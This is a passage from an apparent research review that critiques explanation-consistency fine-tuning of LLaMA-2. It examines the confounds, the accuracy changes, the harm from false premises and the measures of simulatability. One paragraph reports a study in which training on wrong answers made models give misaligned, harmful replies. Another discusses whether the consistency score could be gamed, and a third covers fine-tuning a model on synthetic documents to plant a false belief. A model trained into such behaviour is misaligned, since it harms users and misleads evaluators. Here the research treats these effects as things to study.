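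For *The Flash*, consistency rose from 0.00 to 0.74 when a specific fact about the show's renewal replaced a false rule about when shows end. The two scores come from different tests, because GPT-4 writes related questions to suit each explanation. The baseline's rule leads to questions about how long other shows last, whereas the new explanation leads to questions about *The Flash* and its network. The new explanation may have scored better partly because it is narrower. Chen, Zhong and colleagues had a second measure for this, generality, but the EC-finetuning paper doesn't report it, so it is unknown how much of the average gain came from narrower explanations.

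Both models gave the same correct release years for the Marvel films, but consistency rose from 0.06 to 0.95. Chen, Singh and colleagues therefore attribute the gain to changed answers.

The change here is almost entirely in the answers, and it is welcome because the explanation was true and the answers became more consistent with it. One small difference is that the EC-finetuned model used the films' full titles, *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* and *Avengers: Age of Ultron*. If GPT-4 copied those titles into its follow-ups, the EC-finetuned model faced clearer questions than the baseline did. Isolating the change in answers would require giving both models identical follow-ups.

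Each example's score is based on perhaps 15 to 20 follow-up questions. Ten follow-ups can't produce a score of 0.95 or 0.74, but 19 matches out of 20 and 14 out of 19 can, and one version of the question-writing prompt in the appendix asks GPT-4 for 20. With that many questions, changes of this size are hard to dismiss as a few lucky guesses.

Two chosen examples can't show how common each route was. With hundreds of test questions and two separately trained models, some explanations would improve and others would get worse even if EC-finetuning had no effect on average. The paper doesn't include an example in which consistency fell, or report how many gains came with a changed explanation.

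### Extra data and stronger teachers

EC-finetuning uses more training examples than the baseline. More capable models write these examples, which contain new types of question and answers that agree with earlier explanations. Only the agreement with earlier explanations is specific to the method, but the comparison with the baseline measures the combined effect of all four changes.

In a better control, GPT-4 would write the same follow-up questions, Claude-2 would answer them without having read the starting explanation, and LLaMA-2 would train on the resulting examples. The questions would match those in EC-finetuning in number, style and source, and only the deliberate agreement with the starting explanation would be missing. If the control model gained as much consistency, that agreement would be unnecessary. Chen, Singh and colleagues did not run this control, or one that gave the baseline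 an equal amount of extra text.

They argue indirectly that their gain differs from that of ordinary fine-tuning. Across datasets, improvements in consistency had no correlation with improvements in accuracy (0.001). If the extra examples had merely made LLaMA-2 better at answering questions, the two might be expected to rise together. The gains on related questions in the main results also give a correlation of about zero across the 11 datasets. But with so few datasets, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.6 and 0.6. Extra training could also make answers more consistent without making them more accurate, as seems to have happened on PubMedQA.

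The second confound is the quality of the text. GPT-4 and Claude-2 were much stronger models than LLaMA-2 13B, and training a weaker model on a stronger one's output, known as distillation, often improves the weaker model in many ways. The relative gain on StrategyQA was 10.3% when the stronger models wrote the synthetic data, but 4.4% when LLaMA-2 wrote it itself. So the method doesn't depend entirely on stronger models, but more than half of the gain disappeared without them. Distillation may not explain the whole difference. LLaMA-2 may also have been worse at writing answerable follow-ups and at keeping its answers in line with the starting explanation, which would have made the synthetic data less consistent.

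Models can also be trained for consistency without explanations. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, trained two smaller models, Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct, on paraphrased questions with matching answers. A capable model, such as GPT-4, rewrites each question by substituting synonyms or changing word forms, sentence structure or conjunctions. The procedure then collects brief answers to all the paraphrases and asks the model to pick the best one for each paraphrase from a list that also includes the known correct answer.

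Fine-tuning more than doubled the smaller models' consistency, measured as the average similarity between a model's answers to paraphrases of one question. Consistency also improved on datasets outside the training data. The size of the gain isn't comparable with the 3.4 points for EC-finetuning, because the measure is different and the starting point was a model without this fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a model can learn to answer paraphrases more consistently from a stronger model's examples, even when they contain no explanations. EC-finetuning's gains on rephrased questions could have the same source. But Raj and colleagues also selected training answers that agreed with one another, so their result doesn't isolate the benefit of learning from a stronger model.

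EC-finetuning may also have made LLaMA-2's answers easier to predict for a reader who ignores the explanations. Hase and Potts checked for this in their own method, which rewards reasoning that helps a simulator predict the model's answers. They ran a second simulator that could read the model's original answer but not its reasoning. The second simulator also improved on two of four datasets with generated follow-ups, and Hase and Potts concluded that the gain came from changed answers rather than better reasoning. Chen, Singh and colleagues report no comparable test, so it is unclear how much of their 6.6-point and 3.3-point gains came from better explanations and how much from more predictable answers.

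### Replication and reuse

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated these results or published EC-finetuning results for another model. The evidence comes from one group, Chen, Singh and colleagues, and one 2023 model, which they chose because they lacked the computing power for models above 13 billion parameters. The code is public, but the paper's Hugging Face page listed no linked models or datasets in mid-2024.

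Later researchers have cited the paper more than they have used its method. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) lists it as a reference. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026) cites it for the idea of consistency across similar examples and tests whether one model's reasoning leads other models to the same behaviour. Hase and Potts name EC-finetuning as one of the two methods most similar to theirs, but they report a comparison with the other, which trains models to mention misleading hints that influenced them.

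Two related studies raise doubts about whether imitation is the best way to train for consistency. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly each word of a question influenced a model's answer and its explanation, then scored how well the two rankings matched. The model sampled five explanations per question, and the researchers used the best- and worst-matching ones as training pairs. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs improved the match, but supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not produce a comparable gain. Zhao also found that preference training worked better than supervised fine-tuning, using models that included a chat version of LLaMA-2 13B. Both studies measured how well an explanation fits the answer it accompanies, so their results don't show how preference training would affect answers to follow-up questions.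 A direct test would be to pair the consistent follow-up answers from EC-finetuning with inconsistent ones and train the same model on these pairs.

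## Effects on task accuracy

A model can become more consistent by giving more wrong answers, so the consistency gains need a separate check on accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly. Chen, Singh and colleagues measured accuracy for the same two models and report modest relative gains of 5.2% on the datasets used in training and 4.3% on the unseen ones.

| Dataset | Baseline | EC-finetuned | Change in points | Change ÷ standard error |
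|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.1 ± 1.7 | 74.4 ± 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| MedQA-Diff | 52.9 ± 2.3 | 56.6 ± 2.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| MedQA-Sim | 53.1 ± 2.2 | 55.1 ± 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| MedMCQA | 45.5 ± 2.1 | 49.2 ± 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 |
| Trained average | 56.1 | 58.8 | 2.7 | |
| BoolQ | 56.1 ± 2.3 | 62.9 ± 2.3 | 6.8 | 2.1 |
| NQ | 60.8 ± 2.3 | 68.8 ± 2.2 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| MS-Marco | 60.0 ± 2.3 | 68.7 ± 2.1 | 8.7 | 2.8 |
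| OBQA | 78.9 ± 1.9 | 74.9 ± 2.0 | −4.0 | −1.4 |
| MMLU-Medical | 71.4 ± 2.1 | 68.7 ± 2.1 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| PubMedQA | 59.3 ± 2.4 | 61.1 ± 2.4 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.2 ± 1.9 | 76.3 ± 1.9 | −2.9 | −1.1 |
| Unseen average | 66.5 | 68.8 | 2.3 | |

The last column is calculated as if the errors of the two scores were independent. On that assumption, only three changes are more than twice their standard error, and all three are gains on the datasets built from search-engine questions. The average gain on unseen data comes entirely from these three datasets, since accuracy on the other four unseen datasets fell by 2.0 points on average.

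Accuracy fell on OBQA, MMLU-Medical and ARC-Easy, which the paper's text doesn't mention. Each drop could be due to chance, but the tests were too small to rule out a real decline. With 500 questions and accuracy near 60%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a change must reach roughly 6 points to be distinguished from chance. Detecting a 3-point loss would take about 2,100 questions. For OBQA, the data are consistent with anything from a 9-point loss to a 1-point gain.

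These figures are conservative, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, the fall on OBQA would be just over twice its standard error. Question-by-question results would show the actual correlation, but the paper reports only totals.

The changes in accuracy differ across the seven unseen datasets by more than chance would explain. If the true change were the same for all seven, sampling noise would produce a spread this wide only about 0.2% of the time. Accuracy fell on the three datasets where the baseline scored highest, all above 70%. It rose on the other four, where the baseline scored below 61% on yes/no questions that guessing would get about half right. The extra training may have helped where LLaMA-2 scored little better than chance and disrupted some of what it had already learned elsewhere.

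### When LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data

When LLaMA-2 13B generated all of its own synthetic data, consistency on StrategyQA rose by a relative 4.4%, but accuracy fell by 5.4%. Chen, Singh and colleagues report results for this version only on StrategyQA.

The paper doesn't state whether the fall in accuracy is relative or in percentage points. If accuracy started at the 73.1% in the table, a relative fall would leave it at 69.2%, and a fall in percentage points would leave it at 67.7%. The standard error of such a change is about 2.4 points, so a relative fall would be 1.7 standard errors and a fall in percentage points would be 2.3. The reader therefore can't tell whether the fall meets the usual threshold for statistical significance.

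In the main run, consistency on StrategyQA rose by 10.3% and accuracy rose slightly. The two runs may have differed in more than the writer of the data. The main run covered several datasets, but the paper describes the other only as a run on StrategyQA, so it may not have included the medical examples. The paper also doesn't report the other run's scores, standard errors or number of synthetic examples.

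Chen, Singh and colleagues conclude that the method can work with relatively small models but may reduce their accuracy. The same loss could have occurred in the main run but been offset by the useful facts and better reasoning in the stronger models' text. This matters most to a developer whose model is already among the best available. No stronger model exists to write its training data, so the LLaMA-2-only run is the closer precedent, even though LLaMA-2 is old and weak.

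### How one false explanation could lower accuracy

Nobody measured how many training texts were false in either run, so any explanation of the lost accuracy is an inference. The most likely cause is the rule that follow-up answers must agree with the starting explanation even when it is wrong. In the sparrow example, only two of the eight follow-ups to "all birds can fly", those about penguins and ostriches, would get false answers. But the model would be trained on the false sentence "All birds can fly" in all eight texts. Removing the texts with wrong answers would still leave six that contain it.

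A weak writer can also get a background fact wrong, such as what pigs eat, or draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. The baseline LLaMA-2 answered about 27% of StrategyQA questions incorrectly, so if it also wrote the starting explanations, many of them were probably false.

Later experiments show that training a model on a false statement can cause errors beyond repeating that statement. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on statements that gave countries the wrong capital, such as Berlin for France. They compared each model with a copy trained on matching true statements. Both answered yes/no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule converted the answers into a choice among eight cities. Training on the false statements lowered accuracy in every model, by 3.3 to 26.4 points. Gemma-2-9B lost the most accuracy,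 but its choices of the false capital rose by only 10.3 points, so most of its new errors were other cities.

Each false capital appeared in 1,000 statements, while one false explanation would produce only about ten texts in EC-finetuning, so the size of the damage doesn't carry over. Tian and Rizoiu also found that most of the loss on unrelated questions was ordinary forgetting, which can follow any further training. After training on false capitals, Qwen3.5-9B scored 4.4 points lower than before on the full MMLU exam collection, but only 0.3 points lower than the copy trained on true ones. EC-finetuning had no matching truthful control, so forgetting could explain the falls on OBQA, MMLU-Medical and ARC-Easy just as well as false premises could.

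Plausible falsehoods may do more harm than absurd ones. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a single false claim, for example that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. They then tested the model on tasks indirectly related to the claim, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models applied many of the false claims in such tasks, but claims that contradicted basic world knowledge were fragile. A model trained to accept an inverse-cube law of gravity used it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. By analogy, "omnivores can use chopsticks" might do little lasting damage, while "TV shows are typically cancelled after 3 seasons" is believable enough to persist.

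Training a model to extend only its true rules would be hard. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that models generalise correctly from newly learned facts and hallucinate from them for the same reason, which is that they associate concepts whether or not those concepts are causally linked.

Explanation-consistency fine-tuning could also have a side effect outside the task. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), training models on increasingly wrong answers lowered their belief in the true ones and made their replies to unrelated questions more misaligned, meaning harmful or otherwise concerning. Training on mildly wrong mathematics problems led to 4% misaligned replies, and training on the most wrong set led to over 60%. Chen, Singh and colleagues did not test for this effect, which could be much weaker or absent in their models because their data mix true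 and false statements.

There is also evidence that flawed training text need not reduce accuracy. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base gained 21.5 points on its own training questions after fine-tuning on incorrect reasoning, compared with 23.3 points after fine-tuning on correct reasoning. The suggested explanation is that the model learned useful reasoning patterns from the flawed examples instead of memorising their wrong answers. That benefit is probably smaller in EC-finetuning, because the training texts are a few sentences long and consist mostly of factual claims, and because the comparison is with an already fine-tuned baseline.

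### How deductive closure training handles truth

A method from the same month as EC-finetuning also trains on the implications of a starting statement, but it allows the starting statement to be wrong. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, begin with a "seed" statement, which the model may have written itself. The model generates statements that the seed implies and others that contradict it. It then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, including the seed, and the procedure picks the most probable set of truth values that hangs together:

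$$T^* = \arg\max_T \; c(T)\prod_j p(t_j \mid r_j)$$

$r_j$ is a statement, $t_j$ is the truth value assigned to it, and $p(t_j \mid r_j)$ is the probability the model gives that value. $T$ is a full assignment of truth values to the seed and the generated statements. $c(T)$ is 1 if the assignment is logically consistent and 0 otherwise. If the seed is true, all its implications must be true and everything that contradicts it must be false. If the seed is false, the other statements can take any value.

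Suppose a model gives the seed statement "all birds can fly" a probability of 0.6, "eagles can fly" 0.98 and "penguins can fly" 0.05. (These figures are invented.) Accepting the seed means accepting both implications, which gives 0.6 × 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.029. If the procedure rejects the seed, it can still accept the statement about eagles and reject the one about penguins, which gives 0.4 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.372. The second assignment is about 13 times more probable, so the procedure rejects the seed even though the model gave it a probability above 0.5. Fine-tuning then uses only the statement about eagles. For fact-checking tasks, it can also use the two rejected statements as examples labelled "false".

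EC-finetuning treats every starting explanation as true. Deductive closure training has a mode that does the same with its starting statements, but Akyürek and colleagues intend it for statements from a trusted source or for facts that someone wants to insert on purpose. A false premise can lead a model to further false claims when the model combines it with correct background knowledge. For example, one inserted falsehood linked the former basketball player Chauncey Billups to pesäpallo, a Finnish bat-and-ball game. The model combined this with the fact that pesäpallo is popular in Finland and generated the claim that Billups was born there.

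Akyürek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7B on CREAK, a set of true and false claims about people, places and things. Starting from statements that the model wrote itself, the method raised accuracy from 71.7% with prompting alone to 83.5%. Without the truth check, accuracy was 77.5%. The 6-point gap suggests that the check helps, but scores varied by about 3 points across three runs, and Akyürek and colleagues say only that the full method "may outperform" the version without it. On pairs of opposite claims, the method reduced how often the model called both true from 34.4% to 19.2% and raised its accuracy from 63.2% to 73.0%.

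In the same experiments, Akyürek and colleagues checked by hand 100 implications and contradictions generated by a model of this family, and only 74 were valid. After an optional step in which the model double-checked each one, 33 remained, of which 27 were valid. If LLaMA-2 13B made mistakes at a similar rate while writing its own EC-finetuning data, it would have drawn some false conclusions even from true explanations.

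Akyürek and colleagues also prove a result for a simplified version without the truth check, which is closer to EC-finetuning. Let $p^*$ be the lowest probability that the answer to a seed question is correct. Training cannot lower the chance of a correct answer to a new question if seeing a correct seed multiplies that chance by at least $1/p^*$ on average. For example, a chance of 0.60 would have to rise to 0.63 if seeds are 95% accurate, but to 0.82 if they are 73% accurate, like the LLaMA-2 baseline on StrategyQA. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the proof assumes unlimited training data. As a rough guide, the result suggests why the quality of the starting explanations matters so much.

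The truth check relies on the model's own estimates, so it can't remove a falsehood that the model rates as true along with all its consequences. Akyürek and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perpetuate hallucinations and that someone could use it to train a model on logically consistent false facts. They didn't measure the consistency of explanations, so their results can't be compared directly with those of EC-finetuning. Chen, Singh and colleagues don't report a similar check on the starting explanations before any follow-ups are written, though it would be a natural addition. They also don't report dropping explanations that led to a wrong answer, which would be easy because StrategyQA comes with known answers.

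### Consistency as a sign of a correct answer

If false beliefs cause some of the inconsistency, then a model's explanations should be less consistent on the questions it gets wrong. Chen, Singh and colleagues found a weak tendency of this kind. Across the questions in each unseen dataset, the average correlation between consistency and correctness was 0.099 for the baseline and 0.185 after EC-finetuning:

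| Dataset | Baseline correlation | EC-finetuned correlation | Accuracy change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.047 | 0.232 | 6.8 |
| NQ | 0.138 | 0.297 | 8.0 |
| MS-Marco | 0.133 | 0.267 | 8.7 |
| OBQA | 0.219 | 0.264 | −4.0 |
| MMLU-Medical | 0.050 | 0.069 | −2.7 |
| PubMedQA | −0.048 | 0.041 | 1.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.152 | 0.129 | −2.9 |

With about 500 questions, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.045. The correlation clearly rose only on BoolQ, NQ and MS-Marco, the same datasets on which accuracy clearly improved. On the other four, it rose by 0.03 on average.

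A correlation of 0.185 between consistency and correctness is weak but still has some use. If the answers could be split into a consistent half and an inconsistent half with that correlation, then at an overall accuracy of 68.8%, about 77% of the consistent half would be right, compared with 60% of the other half. At the baseline's correlation and accuracy, the figures would be about 71% and 62%. Chen, Singh and colleagues suggest using consistency this way to adjust confidence in a model's answers. To get the consistency score, a user would have to ask a batch of follow-up questions about each answer.

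The stronger correlation fits with consistency having risen more on correct answers (5.7%) than on incorrect ones (1.2%). (The average row in the paper's table gives 5.8% and 0.8%, but the individual datasets average 5.6% and 1.2%, so the figures in the text are probably closer.) On average, inconsistency became a slightly better warning of error, which is mildly reassuring. It would have become a worse one if EC-finetuning had mainly taught LLaMA-2 to defend its mistakes consistently.

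In the published version, Chen, Singh and colleagues add that wrong factual knowledge may partly cause inconsistent explanations, as the false rule about birds does in the penguin example.

Gains in consistency and gains in accuracy have a near-zero correlation across datasets (0.001). The two could be unrelated, or helpful and harmful changes could be canceling out. Eleven datasets are too few to tell, and leaving out MedQA-Diff alone moves the correlation for related questions from about zero to −0.18. Sampling noise also accounts for about half of the variation in the accuracy changes, which would hide part of any real relationship. A better test would check whether each answer that changed to fit an explanation went from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

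## Whether the consistency score measures what a reader can predict

Every consistency gain reported for EC-finetuning depends on using Claude-2 in place of a human reader. Chen, Singh and colleagues describe three checks on the score in an appendix. In one, six people and Claude-2 independently answered 100 follow-up questions drawn from all seven unseen datasets. Claude-2 agreed with the people 73.5% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 73.8% of the time. The researchers judged this sufficient to justify using Claude-2 instead of people.

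These figures are raw agreement, which includes agreement by chance. Two readers who each answered yes at random half the time would agree on 50% of questions. If that is the right chance level here, 73.5% corresponds to a kappa of 0.47, close to the 0.486 between GPT-4 and the Mechanical Turk workers in 2023. So Claude-2 is about as good a stand-in as GPT-4 was, though a sample of 100 questions is too small to rule out a gap of several points.

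People also disagreed with one another on about a quarter of the questions, so a score obtained with one reader may not apply to another. Suppose Claude-2 predicts 80 of a model's 100 answers correctly, and a person agrees with Claude-2 on 73.5% of them. If their disagreements are spread evenly, the person will be right about 64 times (80 × 0.735 + 20 × 0.265). People probably disagree with Claude-2 more often when it is wrong, which would raise the person's score. The paper doesn't report how well the six people predicted LLaMA-2's answers, which would have been more useful than their agreement with Claude-2. It also doesn't report that agreement separately for the baseline and the EC-finetuned model, though a gain measured with Claude-2 holds for people only if Claude-2 represents them equally well on both models' explanations.

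In the second check, the researchers varied how they computed the score. They compared explanations that listed only facts with explanations that also spelled out the reasoning, and explanations with and without the answer. They also had the question writer produce follow-ups either in a list of 20 or one at a time, and made a small change to the end of its prompt. Across 14 combinations, consistency ranged from 82.9% to 88.8%. Each score had a standard error of 2 or 3 points, so chance alone could produce a spread this wide. That is reassuring, but the check was too small to detect a real shift of 3 points, the size of the average gain on unseen data.

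The paper doesn't name the model or dataset behind these 14 scores. Twelve of them are above 84.0%, LLaMA-2's highest score in the main results, so they may come from a different model. The researchers never replaced the reader, but they once replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3 as the question writer, and the score was 83.2% instead of 87.7% under the same settings.

The third check tested whether consistency correlated with explanation length, in case a model could raise its score just by writing more or less. The correlations ranged from −0.066 to 0.084, and none was statistically significant. Chen, Singh and colleagues conclude that the score "cannot be easily hacked", but this goes further than the evidence. They measured natural variation in length and didn't try to train a model to exploit the score. Length is also a poor guide to how much an explanation commits the model to. "Songbirds can fly"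 is about as short as "all birds can fly", but it covers fewer birds, so the model has fewer chances to contradict it.

### Claude-2 as teacher and reader

Claude-2 wrote the answers that LLaMA-2 was fine-tuned on, and then predicted LLaMA-2's answers in the test. The appendix lists only one prompt for answering follow-ups from an explanation, so Claude-2 may have had the same instructions for both tasks. LLaMA-2 could therefore have raised its score by learning how Claude-2 infers answers from explanations.

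One of the demonstrations in that prompt shows how this could happen. The starting explanation is that a bee hummingbird weighs about 2 grams and a pea weighs about 1 gram. The follow-up question is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The demonstrated answer is yes, because a dollar bill weighs about 1 gram. Another reader might think the question is unsettled, since the explanation doesn't mention dollar bills. A stricter reader might answer no, because two things that each weigh "about" a gram will rarely balance. After imitating many answers like this, LLaMA-2 would tend to treat roughly equal quantities as equal. Claude-2 would then predict LLaMA-2's answers well, but the stricter reader would predict them no better than before.

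LLaMA-2 could also pick up Claude-2's factual beliefs. Claude-2 uses its own knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation, both when it writes the training answers and when it predicts answers in the test. If Claude-2 wrongly believed that a dollar bill weighs 5 grams, LLaMA-2 would learn the mistake and Claude-2 would predict it correctly, but a person who knew the true weight would not. Where Claude-2's facts are right, people benefit too, but from LLaMA-2's better knowledge rather than its explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, objects that the same pea and dollar bill question, which also appeared in the 2023 study, mainly tests what the model knows about the weight of money.

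Rescoring the test with a different reader would only require new predictions, since the explanations, follow-ups and LLaMA-2's answers already exist. If human readers also predicted 7.8 points more of the answers on StrategyQA after EC-finetuning, the overlap between teacher and reader would not have inflated the gain. If they gained only 3 points, the other 4.8 points would be specific to Claude-2.

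The run in which LLaMA-2 wrote its own training data offers some indirect evidence. Consistency on StrategyQA still rose by about 3.3 points, if the baseline was the same. Imitation of Claude-2 can't explain that gain, but it could explain part of the other 4.5 points gained in the main run, as could the better quality of the stronger models' text.

A more demanding test would change the measure as well as the reader. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) proposes fine-tuning a model on one kind of faithfulness test and checking whether it improves on others. EC-finetuning trains and tests on the same kind of task, in which the model answers a follow-up question and is scored on whether the answer fits an explanation. Improvement on a different kind of test would be harder to attribute to a learned convention.

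### What a reader could predict without the explanation

The consistency score counts every correct prediction, including those the reader would have made without seeing the explanation. A well-informed reader can often predict a model's answer by working out the right one, because capable models are usually right.

Suppose a simulator knows the correct answer to all of 100 yes/no follow-ups. Before training, the model answers 70 correctly, so the simulator can match 70 answers with no explanation at all. After training, the model answers 80 correctly. With these invented figures, the results might be:

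| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions without the explanation | 70 | 80 |
| Correct predictions with the explanation | 76 | 84 |
| Added by the explanation | 6 | 4 |

Consistency (middle row) rises by 8 points, almost exactly the gain reported on StrategyQA. But the explanation now adds only four correct predictions, down from six. A researcher who looked only at consistency would conclude that the explanations had become more useful.

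This probably doesn't fully explain EC-finetuning's results. LLaMA-2's accuracy on the original StrategyQA questions rose by only 1.3 points, far less than the 10 in the example, although its accuracy on the follow-ups could have risen more. On PubMedQA, the baseline model was right only 59.3% of the time, yet Claude-2 predicted 79.5% of its answers to related questions. If the follow-ups were about as hard as the original questions, predicting the correct answer each time would have matched only about 59% of the model's answers, so something else must have helped. The explanation is the obvious candidate, but the model's original answer could also have helped, as could a shared habit such as both models answering yes most of the time.

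To separate these, the simulator has to make each prediction twice, once with the explanation and once without it. Chen, Singh and colleagues collected only the predictions made with the explanation, as did Chen, Zhong and colleagues in 2023.

### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues turned the comparison into a measure called normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

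$\text{Acc}_{\text{with}}$ is the share of answers that the simulator predicts correctly when it is given the explanation, and $\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$ is the share when it is given only the original question, the model's answer and the follow-up. The numerator is the improvement due to the explanation, and the denominator is the largest possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means the explanation makes every prediction correct, 0 means it doesn't change accuracy, and a negative value means it lowers accuracy.

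For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, simulators correctly predicted 72.50% of answers without explanations and 82.05% with them. The improvement is 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so the NSG is 0.347. This means simulators made about a third fewer wrong predictions when they had the explanations.

In the invented example, the NSG is 6/30 = 0.20 before training and 4/20 = 0.20 afterwards. So consistency went up, the number of correct predictions the explanation added went down, and the share of avoidable errors it removed stayed the same. Consistency is the more useful measure for someone who only wants a predictable model, but NSG is better for judging the explanations.

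NSG becomes unstable when a model is very easy to predict. If a simulator is right 98 times out of 100 without the explanation, one extra correct prediction raises the NSG by 50 percentage points. An NSG of 100% would also require predicting every answer correctly, which is impossible when a model answers the same question differently on different runs. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling two models repeatedly. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect reader could reach an NSG of at most 77.8%, and the measured value was 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. The random variation that *From Plausible to Actionable* warns about therefore explains only a minority of the failures in these two models.

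### Eighteen models with and without their explanations

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from late 2025 and earlier, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Six of their seven datasets contain records about people, such as patients who may have heart disease or employees who may leave their jobs. The seventh contains moral dilemmas about a car that can't avoid hitting someone. The model made a yes/no judgement about one record and explained its judgement. The follow-up was usually another real record that differed in at most two features, for example a patient in a different age group. Using real records avoids the absurd or irrelevant questions that language models sometimes write. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs.

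Five language models acted as simulators. Explanations improved their average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, had the lowest NSG. Among the proprietary models, size made no clear difference.

The results also show how much depends on the choice of reader. The last column here follows from the two accuracy columns:

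| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 76.9 | 34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9 | 77.8 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2 | 79.5 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9 | 83.2 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4 | 84.2 | 23 |

The two strongest simulators gained about half as many points as the other three, and their NSG was lower too, so the normalization doesn't fully correct for a reader's ability. The simulators agreed much more on which models had the more useful explanations, and their rankings of the 18 models had a Kendall's W of 0.75, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Gemma 3 27B appeared to favour explanations from its own family, but the two OpenAI simulators did not. For EC-finetuning, the agreement in rankings suggests that another reader would probably rank the two versions of LLaMA-2 the same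 way if the difference between them is large. The exact size of a gain measured with one reader is unreliable, and so is its direction when the gain is only a few points.

Part of the benefit came from reducing how often simulators wrongly expected a model's answer to change. When a model gave the same answer to both records, simulators made this error 17% to 39% of the time without the explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with it. Almost any sensible explanation might have this effect by making the original answer look well founded.

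To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations had an NSG of 30.2% to 35.9%, depending on the family, and the borrowed ones had 28.0% to 33.2%. The model's own were better in every family, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged self-knowledge. But the borrowed explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the benefit came from a reasonable justification for the answer, which another model could have supplied. Even if EC-finetuning did raise LLaMA-2's NSG, the explanations might not describe anything particular to LLaMA-2.

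Although the averages don't show it, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five simulators with the wrong prediction. In one case GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men. This has the same structure as the penguin example, in a much newer model. The 5% to 15% may overstate the harm done by explanations, because it may include cases that all five simulators would have gotten wrong without one.

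NSG also varied by subject, from 42.8% on diabetes records to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on the dilemmas, which means that readers would have done better without its explanations. In tests with Qwen3-32B, NSG fell as the two records differed in more features. EC-finetuning's follow-ups can differ much more from the original question. For example, a question about bears can lead to one about pigs because the same rule about omnivores applies to both. Results from nearly identical records may therefore overstate how much explanations help readers predict answers to such follow-ups.

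### A baseline on StrategyQA

Hong and Roth's January 2026 study is the closest to EC-finetuning's own test because it used StrategyQA. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions and explained their answers. Two judges then predicted the models' answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it. Here too, the stronger judge gained about half as much from the explanations as the weaker one.

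These gains may partly reflect a greater willingness to guess. Judges could decline a question if they decided they had too little information to infer an answer. On one kind of follow-up, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was 0.405, which is below chance for yes/no questions, probably because declined questions counted as wrong. An explanation that led the judge to guess would then raise its accuracy even if the guesses were no better than chance. EC-finetuning's consistency score instead excludes unsettled questions.

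Hong and Roth also varied how they made the follow-ups. Language models wrote some freely, while others were controlled edits that replaced a key term with a related one (the car in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a sports car), changed "all" to "some", or added background facts. No single method produced the largest gains throughout, and the best edits for the weaker judge were not always the best for the stronger one. When the question included extra facts, the stronger judge was already right 62.7% of the time without an explanation, which left less room for an explanation to help. The controlled edits gave steadier results than the freely written questions.

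Chen, Singh and colleagues varied the wording of the question-writing prompt and found little change, but all their related questions were freely written. Hong and Roth's results suggest that using a different kind of question could change the size of the effect more than rewording the prompt would.

Their study also included people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to seven follow-ups on each of 50 questions. Participants had to predict what a "robot" would answer rather than give their own opinion. They also had to rate their confidence and write a short reason. Explanations improved both the people's and the judges' accuracy. This is the most direct evidence that explanations can help human readers on a task like EC-finetuning's, although GPT-4 was not EC-finetuned.

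### Predicting longer texts

All of these tests use yes-or-no answers. In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues extended the score to news summaries and replies to medical questions. No reader could predict the exact wording of a summary, so they broke each explanation into small units and checked what fraction appeared in the model's next output. If the explanation is that a summary should include the key event and a quotation, and the next summary includes only the event, the score is 0.5.

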